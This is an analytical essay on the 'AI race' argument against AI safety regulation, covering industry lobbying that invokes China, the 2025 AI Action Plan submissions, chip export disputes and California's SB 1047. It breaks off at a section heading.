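# Speed over regulation in the AI industry, and the race argument against safety rules

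## What the race argument claims and how it can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies compete to release the most capable models and to build data centres, the warehouses of specialised computers that train and run them. Most of the leading companies are American, and their nearest foreign competitors are Chinese. Legislators in Washington, in the US states and abroad have proposed safety rules, meaning legal duties that aim to reduce harm from AI or its infrastructure. Examples include testing a model before release and getting an air permit before running a power plant. Companies and officials often respond with the race argument, which says that such a rule would let a rival, usually China, get ahead.

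The race argument has become close to official policy in the United States. The Trump administration titled its AI Action Plan of July 2025 "Winning the Race" and made dominance in that race its main goal. By then, President Trump had already rescinded an order by President Biden that required AI companies to report basic safety information (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*).

### Two complaints about the industry

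Critics accuse AI companies of moving faster than the law can keep up, and of citing competition with China to prevent regulation. Either accusation could be true without the other, and they need different evidence.

Outrunning the law means building and releasing so fast that lawmakers can respond only after the fact, for example once a data centre is finished or a product has hundreds of millions of users. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez think this is happening. Sanders's office says in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* that their 2026 bill for a moratorium on new data centres would slow AI to "give democracy a chance to catch up". The consumer group Public Citizen writes that construction is going on "at breakneck speed and with little to no government oversight".

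McNeal argues the opposite in a newspaper column, that lawmakers restrict AI because of speculative harms and nobody counts what the public loses by the delay. Some evidence also suggests that local governments are keeping up quite well. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, cites a count of at least 48 data-centre projects, worth $156 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in 2025. Cawley (2026), in *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group*, reports that the three companies formed the group in October 2026 and that its first job is to stop states from blocking data centres, which suggests that states can in fact constrain them. The complaint about speed fits federal law on AI models better than it fits local decisions about land.

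The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, is among those who make the complaint about China. The institute finds that people invoke the race in fights over antitrust, privacy and public subsidy. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the resulting policy, in which governments give up safety oversight because they believe speed will bring security.

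The people accused rarely deny that they invoke China, but they say the danger is real. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes that case against the September 2026 proposal by Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, that leading developers slow down. Vice President JD Vance has offered a different defence, saying that AI companies are "begging the government to regulate them" (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*). The lobbying record, which the next section covers, can show how often and when companies invoke China, but not whether they are right, because a lobbyist with a selfish motive may still have a sound argument.

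### Growing first and changing the law afterwards

Some companies deliberately move faster than the law. Barry and Pollman (2016) named this practice in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*. The term covers any company that enters a business knowing that its plan depends largely on getting the law changed. The company starts in a legal grey area, or in clear breach of the law, and grows until it is "too big to ban". If regulators then act against it, it mobilises its customers politically.

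Their main example is the ride-hailing company Uber. Most large cities limited the number of taxi licences, and Uber began operating without them. It reportedly ignored a cease-and-desist demand in San Francisco, its first city. It cut fares so far that at times it was in effect paying people to ride. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed to cap its growth in 2015, Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app. Users who pressed it saw a predicted wait of 25 minutes and then a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan. Barry and Pollman add that a regulator's credible promise not to enforce the existing statute is worth as much to such a company as a new one.

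All this depends on companies growing faster than officials can regulate them. Yishan Wong, a Silicon Valley investor whom Barry and Pollman quote, said of the home-rental company Airbnb that established businesses have to react, then officials have to debate, draft, amend, pass and enforce a rule, and by then the company is global and popular.

For AI, typical times are hard to state, because statutes and permits differ so much, but some dated cases give the scale:

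- **Laws:** The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between. In the US Congress, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, welcomed regulation at a hearing in 2023. In September 2026 members were still debating, with no vote in prospect, according to St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*.
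- **Permits:** The US Clean Air Act gives agencies up to a year from a complete application to decide on many large new sources of pollution.
- **Models:** OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched the method four months later with R1. Arbel and Tokson write that the leading developers now change places on the performance rankings every month.

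A statute takes years, a permit up to about a year, and a new model a few months. This comparison overstates the companies' speed somewhat, since work on a model starts long before its release. Regulators can also move faster than legislatures. China's internet regulator took less than a year to replace rules that generative AI had made obsolete, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation*.

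But Uber is an imperfect model for the AI industry. Barry and Pollman contrast it with the American carmakers, who lobbied against stricter fuel and emissions standards but whose business was legal from the start. An AI company that fights a bill on model testing is acting like the carmakers, while one that runs gas turbines before it has an air permit is much closer to Uber. For that reason, xAI's power plants in Memphis and Southaven have their own section. AI companies do have the popular following that the strategy needs. Altman told senators in May 2025 that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Not everyone thinks the strategy is bad for democracy. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) describes it as a neglected source of democratic feedback on outdated law.

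### Three races under one word

"The AI race" can mean any of three competitions. In the company race, AI developers, most of them American, compete to release the most capable models first. In the national race, states, chiefly the United States and China, compete for the lead in AI. In the diffusion race, countries compete to get the rest of the world to adopt their chips, models and standards, and a country could win without having the best model.

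Speakers move between the three without saying so. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) of a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race" has good examples. Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, said that America had to "run faster", and praised letting computing infrastructure grow "at the rate and pace that the private sector wants". She was using the national race as a reason to let companies set their own speed. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said that the contest with China would turn on "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world", which makes it a diffusion race and a matter of sales. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing the hearing, wanted to beat China by innovating and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". He moved from the national race to the company race, since the developers he would spare from regulation are mostly racing each other.

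People who have different races in mind can favor opposite policies. Anyone who means the diffusion race will want to sell American chips widely. The Standard's *AI execs say US must increase exports improve infrastructure to beat China* reports that the industry used fears about China to lobby for looser export controls. Anyone who means the national race for the best model may want to restrict chip sales instead. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told senators that access to advanced chips was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

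### The argument in five premises

Abiri finds that the race argument assumes that a lead lasts, that rules slow developers down, and that being first brings a net gain in security. The argument also assumes that there is a race and that the rival will keep racing. The full case against a given safety rule is as follows.

1. **There is a race.** Arbel and Tokson deny it, because AI has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing. If they are right, the United States and China still compete, but as they do in other industries, and a safety rule then deserves the ordinary weighing of costs and benefits that drugs and cars get.

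2. **The prize is decisive.** Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is and how long it lasts. Abiri points out that the best American model's advantage on Chatbot Arena, a ranking built from users' votes, fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Defenders reply that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in the most advanced chipmaking machines, and that an AI able to improve itself might pull away for good. If the premise fails, falling behind is a setback that a country can make up. The shrinking gap does not settle the matter, since a thin lead is also an easy one to lose.

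3. **The rule costs meaningful time.** Altman told the 2025 hearing that making developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". Abiri thinks that well-designed rules often speed companies up by reducing uncertainty. If a rule costs little time, it does not matter how real the race is.

4. **The rival will not slow down.** If China would accept a matching limit, both countries could slow and keep their places. China does regulate AI. Its 2023 rules for generative AI kept security assessments, although, as Abiri notes, the final version dropped a blanket licensing requirement that had been in the draft. What China's leaders are aiming at is a question for a later section. Arbel and Tokson warn that the premise can make itself true, because each country reads the other's hurry as a threat and speeds up.

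5. **The loss outweighs the harm prevented.** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has put this almost word for word: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the match between an AI system's behaviour and human intentions. If he is wrong, the rule is worth having even if it does cost the country some ground.

The claim about time is the easiest to check because it can be tested with arithmetic. If a rule delays each US release by a fixed period and China does not slow down, the US lead in released models shrinks by that period once and then stays the same, provided that research continues during the wait. For example, a 30-day review would reduce a four-month lead, the gap between o1 and R1, to about three months, though one pair of models is only a rough guide to a national lead. A rule that slows the research itself is more serious because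 the loss accumulates. Research at 90% of its former speed loses about 1.2 months every year. An argument that might justify rejecting a cap on research can therefore fail completely as a reason to reject a duty to report incidents.

For the race argument to succeed, all five premises must hold for the rule in dispute, which seems to favour the argument's critics. Its defenders can answer that if losing the race would be catastrophic, even a small chance of losing justifies caution about the rule. That is a fair point, but the same reasoning applies to catastrophes that an untested AI system might cause.

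### Constraint, goal or argument

Even if a race exists, it may not be why companies hurry. The race may be a constraint, in that each company would prefer to go slower but would lose its place if it slowed down alone. It may instead be a goal, which companies pursue for profit or prestige and would pursue even without a close rival. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after working there and at OpenAI, wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). The race may also be mainly an argument for winning favorable policy, or what Arbel and Tokson call a "convenient alibi" for developers that neglect safety. One company can fit more than one of these descriptions, but they lead to different expectations.

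| What to watch | Race as constraint | Race as goal | Race as argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule binds every rival | Companies accept it and slow down | Companies comply on paper and look for ways to keep their speed | Companies oppose it anyway |
| Someone proposes limits that outsiders can verify | Companies support them, including checks on themselves | Companies prefer loose pledges | Companies support limits on others |
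| The race bears on some other issue | Companies take the same line even when it costs them money | Companies care only if the issue affects who is first | Companies mention the race only where it helps them |
| The lead grows or shrinks | Hurry eases as the lead grows | Hurry continues at any distance | Any size of lead is a reason to reject the rule |

Clean tests of the first kind are rare, because an American law can bind every American developer but not Chinese ones. Such a law can still test the argument about the race between companies. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model widely in 2026 only after negotiating with the government, and Altman afterwards called this "a very productive process", according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). His comment fits the constraint reading, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill would probably say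 the same whatever it thought.

Support for limits is also hard to interpret. Amodei's September essay said that leading developers "must slow the pace", and Altman and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, agreed within days. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the same essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), called the whole appeal an attempt to protect market dominance. Beijing has its own reasons to say so, but the suspicion is plausible. In *For AI, the Worm Has Turned*, the American venture capital firm Tusk Ventures openly advises AI companies to seek standards that their own product meets, "and ideally only your product". Support is more credible when the limit would hurt the company proposing it and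 outsiders could check that the company complied.

On consistency, the AI Now Institute's examples support the view that companies use the race as an argument against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, and he made a similar point against consent rules for facial recognition. Neither issue has much to do with who builds the best AI model first. Anthropic is a partial counterexample. In September 2025 it barred companies whose majority owners are in China from using its models anywhere in the world, and presumably lost some customers as a result.

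Changes in the US lead over China should be the best test of the race argument, but so far people have made the argument both when the lead seemed to shrink and when it seemed to grow. After DeepSeek's success suggested that China was catching up, the industry asked for more favourable policies. Ferguson recounts that in May 2026 President Trump put off signing an order on voluntary model reviews because "we're leading everybody" and he did not want to get in the way. He gave the same reason for rejecting a slowdown that September, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). This is not strong evidence of bad faith, since a leader has something to protect and a country that is falling behind has ground to make up. A better test would be to ask the people who make the argument how large a lead would be enough for them to accept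 a given rule, since anyone who really feels constrained by the race should be able to name a figure.

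## How companies have used rivalry with China in Washington

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a New Generation AI Development Plan that aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks). He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

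The New Yorker reported that episode, and Liu retells it in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Much of the article rests on *When the Chips are Down* (2026), a study Liu wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. The study traces how the technology industry used the race with China to promote its policies. Liu's account draws on newspaper advertisements, industry papers, congressional testimony and press reports, alongside government contracts, appointments and political donations. It covers in turn the years after the 2017 plan, the Biden administration and the second Trump administration. The main finding is that companies used the same rivalry to get military contracts, export controls (limits on selling advanced chips abroad) and lighter regulation.

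The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that focuses on catastrophic risks and was until recently called Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist, and Hashim edits Transformer. It is also involved in the events the article describes, since it gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic and paid for two of the research institutes that influenced Biden's chip policy. A funder worried about AI risk may well prefer authors who doubt the case against safety rules, but Liu also criticises the foundation's own circle.

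### From a privacy hearing to chip controls

In 2018, the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about privacy because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. At the hearing, he argued against restricting facial recognition, calling Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat". Chinese competition had nothing to do with how Facebook had lost control of the data.

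Military suppliers used the same rivalry to ask for more government spending. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Over roughly the same period, the data company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won one worth $249 million. However, the Pentagon had its own reasons to worry about China and might have spent the money anyway.

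In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI gave the race argument official backing. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it, and many of its members came from industry. The commission wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

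The Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls on advanced chips in October 2022. According to *A Costly Illusion of Control* in The Cairo Review, officials at first worried about anyone misusing advanced AI and later narrowed their concern to China. They came to believe that AGI was close, that it might arrive suddenly and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently. Transformer recounts that WIRED traced much of the work on the controls to a few people who had overlapped at a Georgetown research centre and the White House science office. One was Tarun Chhabra, who later testified for Anthropic. The controls cost American chipmakers sales, which complicates the claim that the race argument simply serves the industry.

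In Congress, companies used rivalry with China mostly to argue against regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI oversight hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses often invoked competition and hostility between countries. The witnesses also linked unfettered development to American values, and several senators then adopted that link. China also served as an example of bad regulation, and one speaker warned against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". These two arguments conflict, because if China regulates AI heavily, it slows its own companies, and an American rule would put American companies at less of a disadvantage.

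### DeepSeek's R1 and the return of deregulation

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, the day President Trump took office and revoked President Biden's order on AI. The next day, Wang told the new president in a full-page Washington Post advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 had proved that Trump was right to revoke Biden's order. He said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

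Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the order, so R1 cannot have been his reason for doing so. But R1 gave companies a new justification for requests they had long been making. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* points out that OpenAI and Meta both cited DeepSeek in support of policies they had lobbied for before the company was well known.

People who disagreed about chips also found support in R1. In a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund argued that export controls were working and quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, who had said, "Bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Phenomenal World (2025) thinks it no less probable that the controls pushed Chinese companies to innovate than that they held those companies back. Both could be right, since a shortage can hold a company back while forcing it to become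 more efficient. But R1 seems to have changed few people's minds about what the United States should do.

Meta also funds the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that took the argument to the public in 2025 with television and Facebook advertisements warning that America was in an AI race with China. Its head, Doug Kelly, said a rush to pass state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, had funded a website with a similar message against California's safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, and new campaign groups with far larger budgets followed. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI. Kelly responded that Chinese propaganda was trying to turn Americans against data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". Evidence about whether a rule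 would slow American companies down can test the claim in the earlier advertisements, but it cannot answer Kelly's claim about whom the rule's supporters were helping.

### What public statements can show about motive

Liu concedes that some of the people who invoke China are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Public statements can show when a company began to use an argument, what it wanted at the time and whether it applied the argument consistently, but not what its leaders believed. A company that wanted a policy before DeepSeek existed must have had another reason for wanting it, though DeepSeek may later have given it a second, sincere reason.

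Private remarks are better evidence than public ones, but they are mixed. Altman's talks with intelligence officials in 2017 look bad for OpenAI, because he had a request for money ready and at least one official came to doubt his story. Biden's officials, who had no products to sell, look better. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that these officials were blunter in private than in public, and that staying ahead of China governed everything they did on AI.

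A history of when companies invoked China also shows little about how often they argued without it. The history did not start from a neutral position either. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an earlier argument by Ó hÉigeartaigh that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction, and that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. A fairer test is to compare what different companies wrote when they all had to answer the same question.

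### OpenAI's five requests

In February 2025, the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. The president had already signed an order making "global dominance" in AI the country's policy, so everyone who replied knew what arguments the White House would welcome. OpenAI (2025) quoted the order at the top of its letter, then said the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and made five sets of requests.

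**State laws.** OpenAI proposed that AI companies could volunteer to work with the federal government, share what they knew about risks and let it test their models. In return, they would be protected from state laws on the security of frontier models, the most capable ones. OpenAI connected this to China by arguing that states can enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. That difference is real, but the "781 and counting" bills OpenAI cited were proposals, and it did not say how much any of them would delay companies. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, adds that leading companies had already made much the same voluntary commitments under Biden, and that OpenAI had been calling loudly for AI legislation a year or two earlier.

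In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a "diffusion rule" that sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy American AI chips. OpenAI wanted to move many more countries into the top tier and remove the caps on what they could buy. It also wanted to keep China in the bottom tier and get US allies to ban chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker. It described the world outside China and its few allies as a "Total Addressable Market", the business term for everyone a company could conceivably sell to. OpenAI used rivalry with China to argue both for restrictions on a competitor and for easier access to customers.

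**Copyright.** OpenAI asked the government to protect the right to train models on copyrighted work under fair use, which allows some copying without permission. It argued that Chinese developers will use the material anyway, and that if American companies cannot, "the race for AI is effectively over". The difference between the two countries is real, but it does not by itself show that American companies would lose. A copyright rule would make them pay for licences or do without some data, and OpenAI did not estimate the cost or the delay. Platformer called the idea that paying for licences would lose the race "absurd". The same argument would also justify excusing American companies from almost any law that Chinese companies ignore.

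OpenAI asked for tax credits, loans and government purchase guarantees to help finance data centres, along with faster approval of power lines, which can take ten years or more to complete. It suggested exempting some projects from federal environmental review, perhaps through "a national security waiver". It also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industrial supplies to national defence, to give data centres high priority for gas turbines and transformers. OpenAI warned that investors' money would otherwise go to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party, but it named no investor who faced that choice.

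In its request on government use of AI, OpenAI wrote that federal security approval for cloud software takes 12 to 18 months, against one to three months for the commercial standard, and that there is no clear evidence the longer process protects data better. It asked for a faster route and for contracts to build models for classified work. The summary of the request mentions Beijing's targets for AI in its administration and military, but China does not appear in the detailed case. If the approval process is slow and adds no protection, the government should fix it whatever China does.

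Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in the letter and calls it "an all-purpose catchphrase". The label is a little unfair to the export request, which is inherently about China. It fits OpenAI's other requests better, because the company barely tried to show how much each measure would affect the American lead.

### What the other companies asked for

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) overlaps with OpenAI's letter on the main points of domestic law. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and it wanted copyright exceptions for training. It also asked that developers not be liable when customers misuse their models, and it opposed disclosure rules that might reveal trade secrets or show adversaries how to get around safeguards. Google wrote of "a global AI competition" but named China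 only in a passage about patents, where it cited the rapid growth in US patents granted to Chinese holders.

A company can argue for preemption (the overriding of state law by federal law) and looser copyright with little mention of China. Google gave the ordinary reasons, that conflicting laws slow companies down and that negotiating with every rights holder takes too long. OpenAI presumably had those reasons too, and added the race with China because it expected that argument to persuade.

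Meta gave its submission to Platformer. Most of it defended open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Meta called them "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China" and warned that export controls on them would let DeepSeek set the world's standard. Clegg (2024) had made a similar case for Meta in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* four months earlier, when the company offered its Llama models to US national security agencies. But China can use open models too, and Platformer notes that researchers had already used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. Meta's position makes much more sense if the aim is to get the world to use American technology than if the aim is to have capabilities that China lacks.

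Anthropic (2025) used China to argue for a safety measure. It reported that the Chinese model R1 had answered most of its questions about making biological weapons, even when the questions were plainly malicious, and concluded that the government needed to be able to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic. If tests showed critical risks to national security, Anthropic wrote, developers "should be required" to carry out such tests. It also asked for something that would help its own business, 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and warned that without it American developers might have to move abroad, perhaps to authoritarian countries offering cheap energy.

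| Company | Requests on domestic law | Requests on exports | Use of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Override state laws, protect training on copyrighted work | Sell freely to more countries, nothing to China | Under all five headings |
| Google | Override state laws on frontier models, keep copyright exceptions, no liability for customers' misuse | Lighter burdens on cloud companies | One passage, on patents |
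| Meta | Declare training on copyrighted work fair use by executive order | No controls on open models | Main reason for open models |
| Anthropic | Federal testing, compulsory if the evidence of risk is strong enough | Tighter chip controls and more enforcement | Testing and chip controls |

### The plan of July 2025

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in the White House (2025) announcement that winning the AI race was "non-negotiable".

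America's AI Action Plan gave most companies something they had asked for. It backed faster construction of AI infrastructure, quicker government purchasing and fewer regulatory barriers. It also discouraged state regulation of AI, though less strongly than some in the industry had hoped. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, praised the plan for not reviving a moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate had just rejected by 99 votes to 1, and for promising to enforce export controls better. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* said that many of the recommendations reflected the company's own, including those on safety testing, but that the country still needed strict chip controls and transparency standards for developers.

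It is hard to say how far the submissions shaped the plan. Several of the officials who wrote it already agreed with the industry, and some had worked in it. Michael Kratsios, one of the three officials who signed the plan, had been a managing director of Scale AI. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Altman had each given $1 million to the president's inauguration fund. But the administration had announced its goal before it asked for comments, so the companies may have been encouraging it to do what it already intended.

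Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant there complained that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

### Selling chips to China or keeping them back

Companies that wanted fewer rules could all cite the race with China without contradicting each other, but they disagreed on chip exports because some wanted to sell China the chips that others wanted to withhold.

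Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has called export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks made the policy argument for this view. He defined winning as an outcome in which "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", meaning everything from chips to finished applications. The argument is that Chinese developers will stay dependent on American hardware if the United States sells to them, but will otherwise buy from Huawei, and their money and expertise will improve its chips. Lisa Su of AMD takes a middle position, accepting controls on the most advanced chips but seeing an opportunity in spreading American technology more widely, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

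Anthropic thinks a lack of computing power is holding China back. In March 2025 it asked the government to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's more advanced chips at the initial training of a model but very good at generating text, which matters because developers now improve models by having them produce many attempted answers and rewarding the good ones. Buyers in middle-tier countries could also order up to 1,700 advanced chips, worth about $40 million, without a review, and Anthropic wanted this limit lowered because smugglers might exploit it. In September 2025 Amodei said that selling such chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country".

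The government has moved towards Nvidia's view. By September 2025 it planned to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) notes that Washington has since allowed Nvidia to ship the H200, a considerably stronger chip than the H20, under certain conditions, and cites this as a sign that the US government has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

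Sacks and Nvidia are talking about the diffusion race, while Anthropic is talking about the national race for the best model, so both camps can say they are winning. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares economic victory to securing oil, and accepts that a country preparing for a war fought with AI would guard its best systems closely. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* says that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would look like.

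The disagreement depends partly on how soon AI might give one country a decisive advantage. If that could happen within a few years, each shipment of chips might matter a great deal, and the benefits of keeping China dependent would come too late. If AI spreads gradually, as electricity did, who supplies the world over the next twenty years matters more. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", but the advances of 2026 have made that judgment look premature. The disagreement also depends on whether China would stay dependent on American chips if it could buy them. The Chinese government wants a domestic chip industry in any case, which weakens Sacks's argument, though a ban gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to switch.

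Supporters of selling chips rarely mention that their case also weakens the argument against safety rules. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter from July 2026, says that American leadership will be judged "not by one frontier AI model" but by how widely AI spreads. If so, a test that delayed one frontier model by a few weeks would do little harm to that leadership. An official who defends selling H200s because no single model decides the race can't easily oppose a short safety review on the grounds that being first is all that matters.

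In the chip dispute, each company's idea of how to beat China suits its business. Nvidia sells chips and wants to sell more of them. Google runs a large cloud business, and complained that the diffusion rule burdened cloud companies. Microsoft, as Meyer reports, wanted more countries in the top tier and better enforcement of a requirement that the most advanced chips go only to data centres the government has certified as secure. Better enforcement would help keep the chips from China, and would also hurt the small providers that compete with Microsoft. Anthropic sells no chips, and controls on them handicap its Chinese competitors. Some of this may be sincere, since people tend to believe in the importance of what they work on, but it is what one would expect if companies used the race mainly as an argument.

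### Reasons to take the concern seriously

Many people with nothing to gain share the worry about China. It unites Democrats and Republicans, who agree on little else in technology policy. Abiri cites Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, saying "we want to win against China" at the same hearing where the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat it. In his farewell address, President Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, but he also warned that AI without safeguards could create new threats. He evidently did not think that worrying about China required giving up on safety.

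The Chinese government announced its goal for 2030, and the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, another developer, have said they want to build AGI. China's leaders may not share that ambition, but American officials faced a real competitor in both 2021 and 2025. OpenAI's warning that Chinese law could force DeepSeek to hand over user data is also reasonable, even if OpenAI benefits from making it.

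Anthropic has also supported measures that cost it money. It has refused business from companies under Chinese ownership and asked for testing that could become a legal requirement for its own models. From March 2025 to September 2026, it kept asking for chip controls while the government moved to loosen them. These costs are modest for a company that would gain from weaker Chinese competitors, but they are more than Nvidia or OpenAI offered to bear in the same debate. The officials who designed the 2022 controls imposed large losses on an American industry for the sake of security, which lobbying for profit does not explain well.

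It seems likely that the concern about China was real in parts of the government and in some companies, and that others learned to attach it to whatever they already wanted. Samm Sacks told Liu that everyone in Washington knows the trick: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". To justify a particular request, even a lobbyist who sincerely fears China has to show that paying for copyright licences or obeying a state law would take away a meaningful part of American developers' lead. OpenAI did not quantify either effect in March 2025.

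## California's SB 1047 and the state safety laws that followed

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener meant to stop the largest AI models from causing catastrophes. Investors, AI companies and members of Congress predicted that it would drive developers out of the state, stifle start-ups and help China. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a much milder law, SB 53, and in December 2025 New York's governor signed a similar one, the RAISE Act. Predictions about the effects of safety rules are usually vague, but those about SB 1047 can be checked against the bill's terms.

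### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to developers that trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) at a computing cost of more than $100 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operations threshold but not the $100 million minimum, which would rise with inflation. A company that fine-tuned another developer's model, meaning that it trained the model further on new data, counted as a developer itself only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

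Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, build a way to shut it down and write a safety protocol that included tests for danger. Before release it had to assess the model and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which meant harm on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million of damage, caused for example by biological weapons or cyberattacks on infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model. From 2026 an outside auditor would check the developer's compliance every year.

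SB 1047 would not have required official approval or a waiting period before a model's release. Developers would have had up to 30 days after the release to submit their first statement of compliance. Their own testing and their lawyers' caution could still have delayed a release, perhaps considerably.

The bill placed liability on the developer. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also ask a court to intervene before any harm occurred. A developer was not automatically liable for a disaster, since a court would consider the quality of its protocol, whether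 the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of similar companies. But the developer's duties extended to copies of the model held by others, including copies whose safeguards someone else had removed.

### Would it have helped China?

Andreessen Horowitz ran the most prominent campaign against the bill. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, the firm claimed on its campaign website that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI development" and offered Californians a form letter to send to their representatives. In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this was "the worst time" to add burdens.

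Other opponents made the race argument more mildly. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from California, wrote that the United States led China but that its lead was "by no means guaranteed". OpenAI (2024) argued that federal rules, unlike a patchwork of state laws, would help the country keep its advantage over China. Neither letter included an estimate of how long SB 1047 would delay a model.

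Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill might help China by driving developers to other states or countries. But a developer that moves from San Francisco to Texas is still American. The firm read the bill as applying only inside California, so that developers could avoid it "by moving out of state". If that reading was right, California might have lost jobs, but the country would have lost little of its lead. If the bill instead applied to any developer doing business in California, moving to Texas would not have helped them avoid it. The prediction that developers would leave California therefore supports the prediction about China only if they would have gone abroad.

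The bill would also have protected the American lead in one respect, through security rules that a country worried about China catching up has good reason to want. Developers would have had to defend their models against sophisticated attackers with significant resources, a description that fits foreign intelligence services. They would also have had to report the theft of a model within 72 hours if it raised the risk of critical harm.

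### Would companies have left California?

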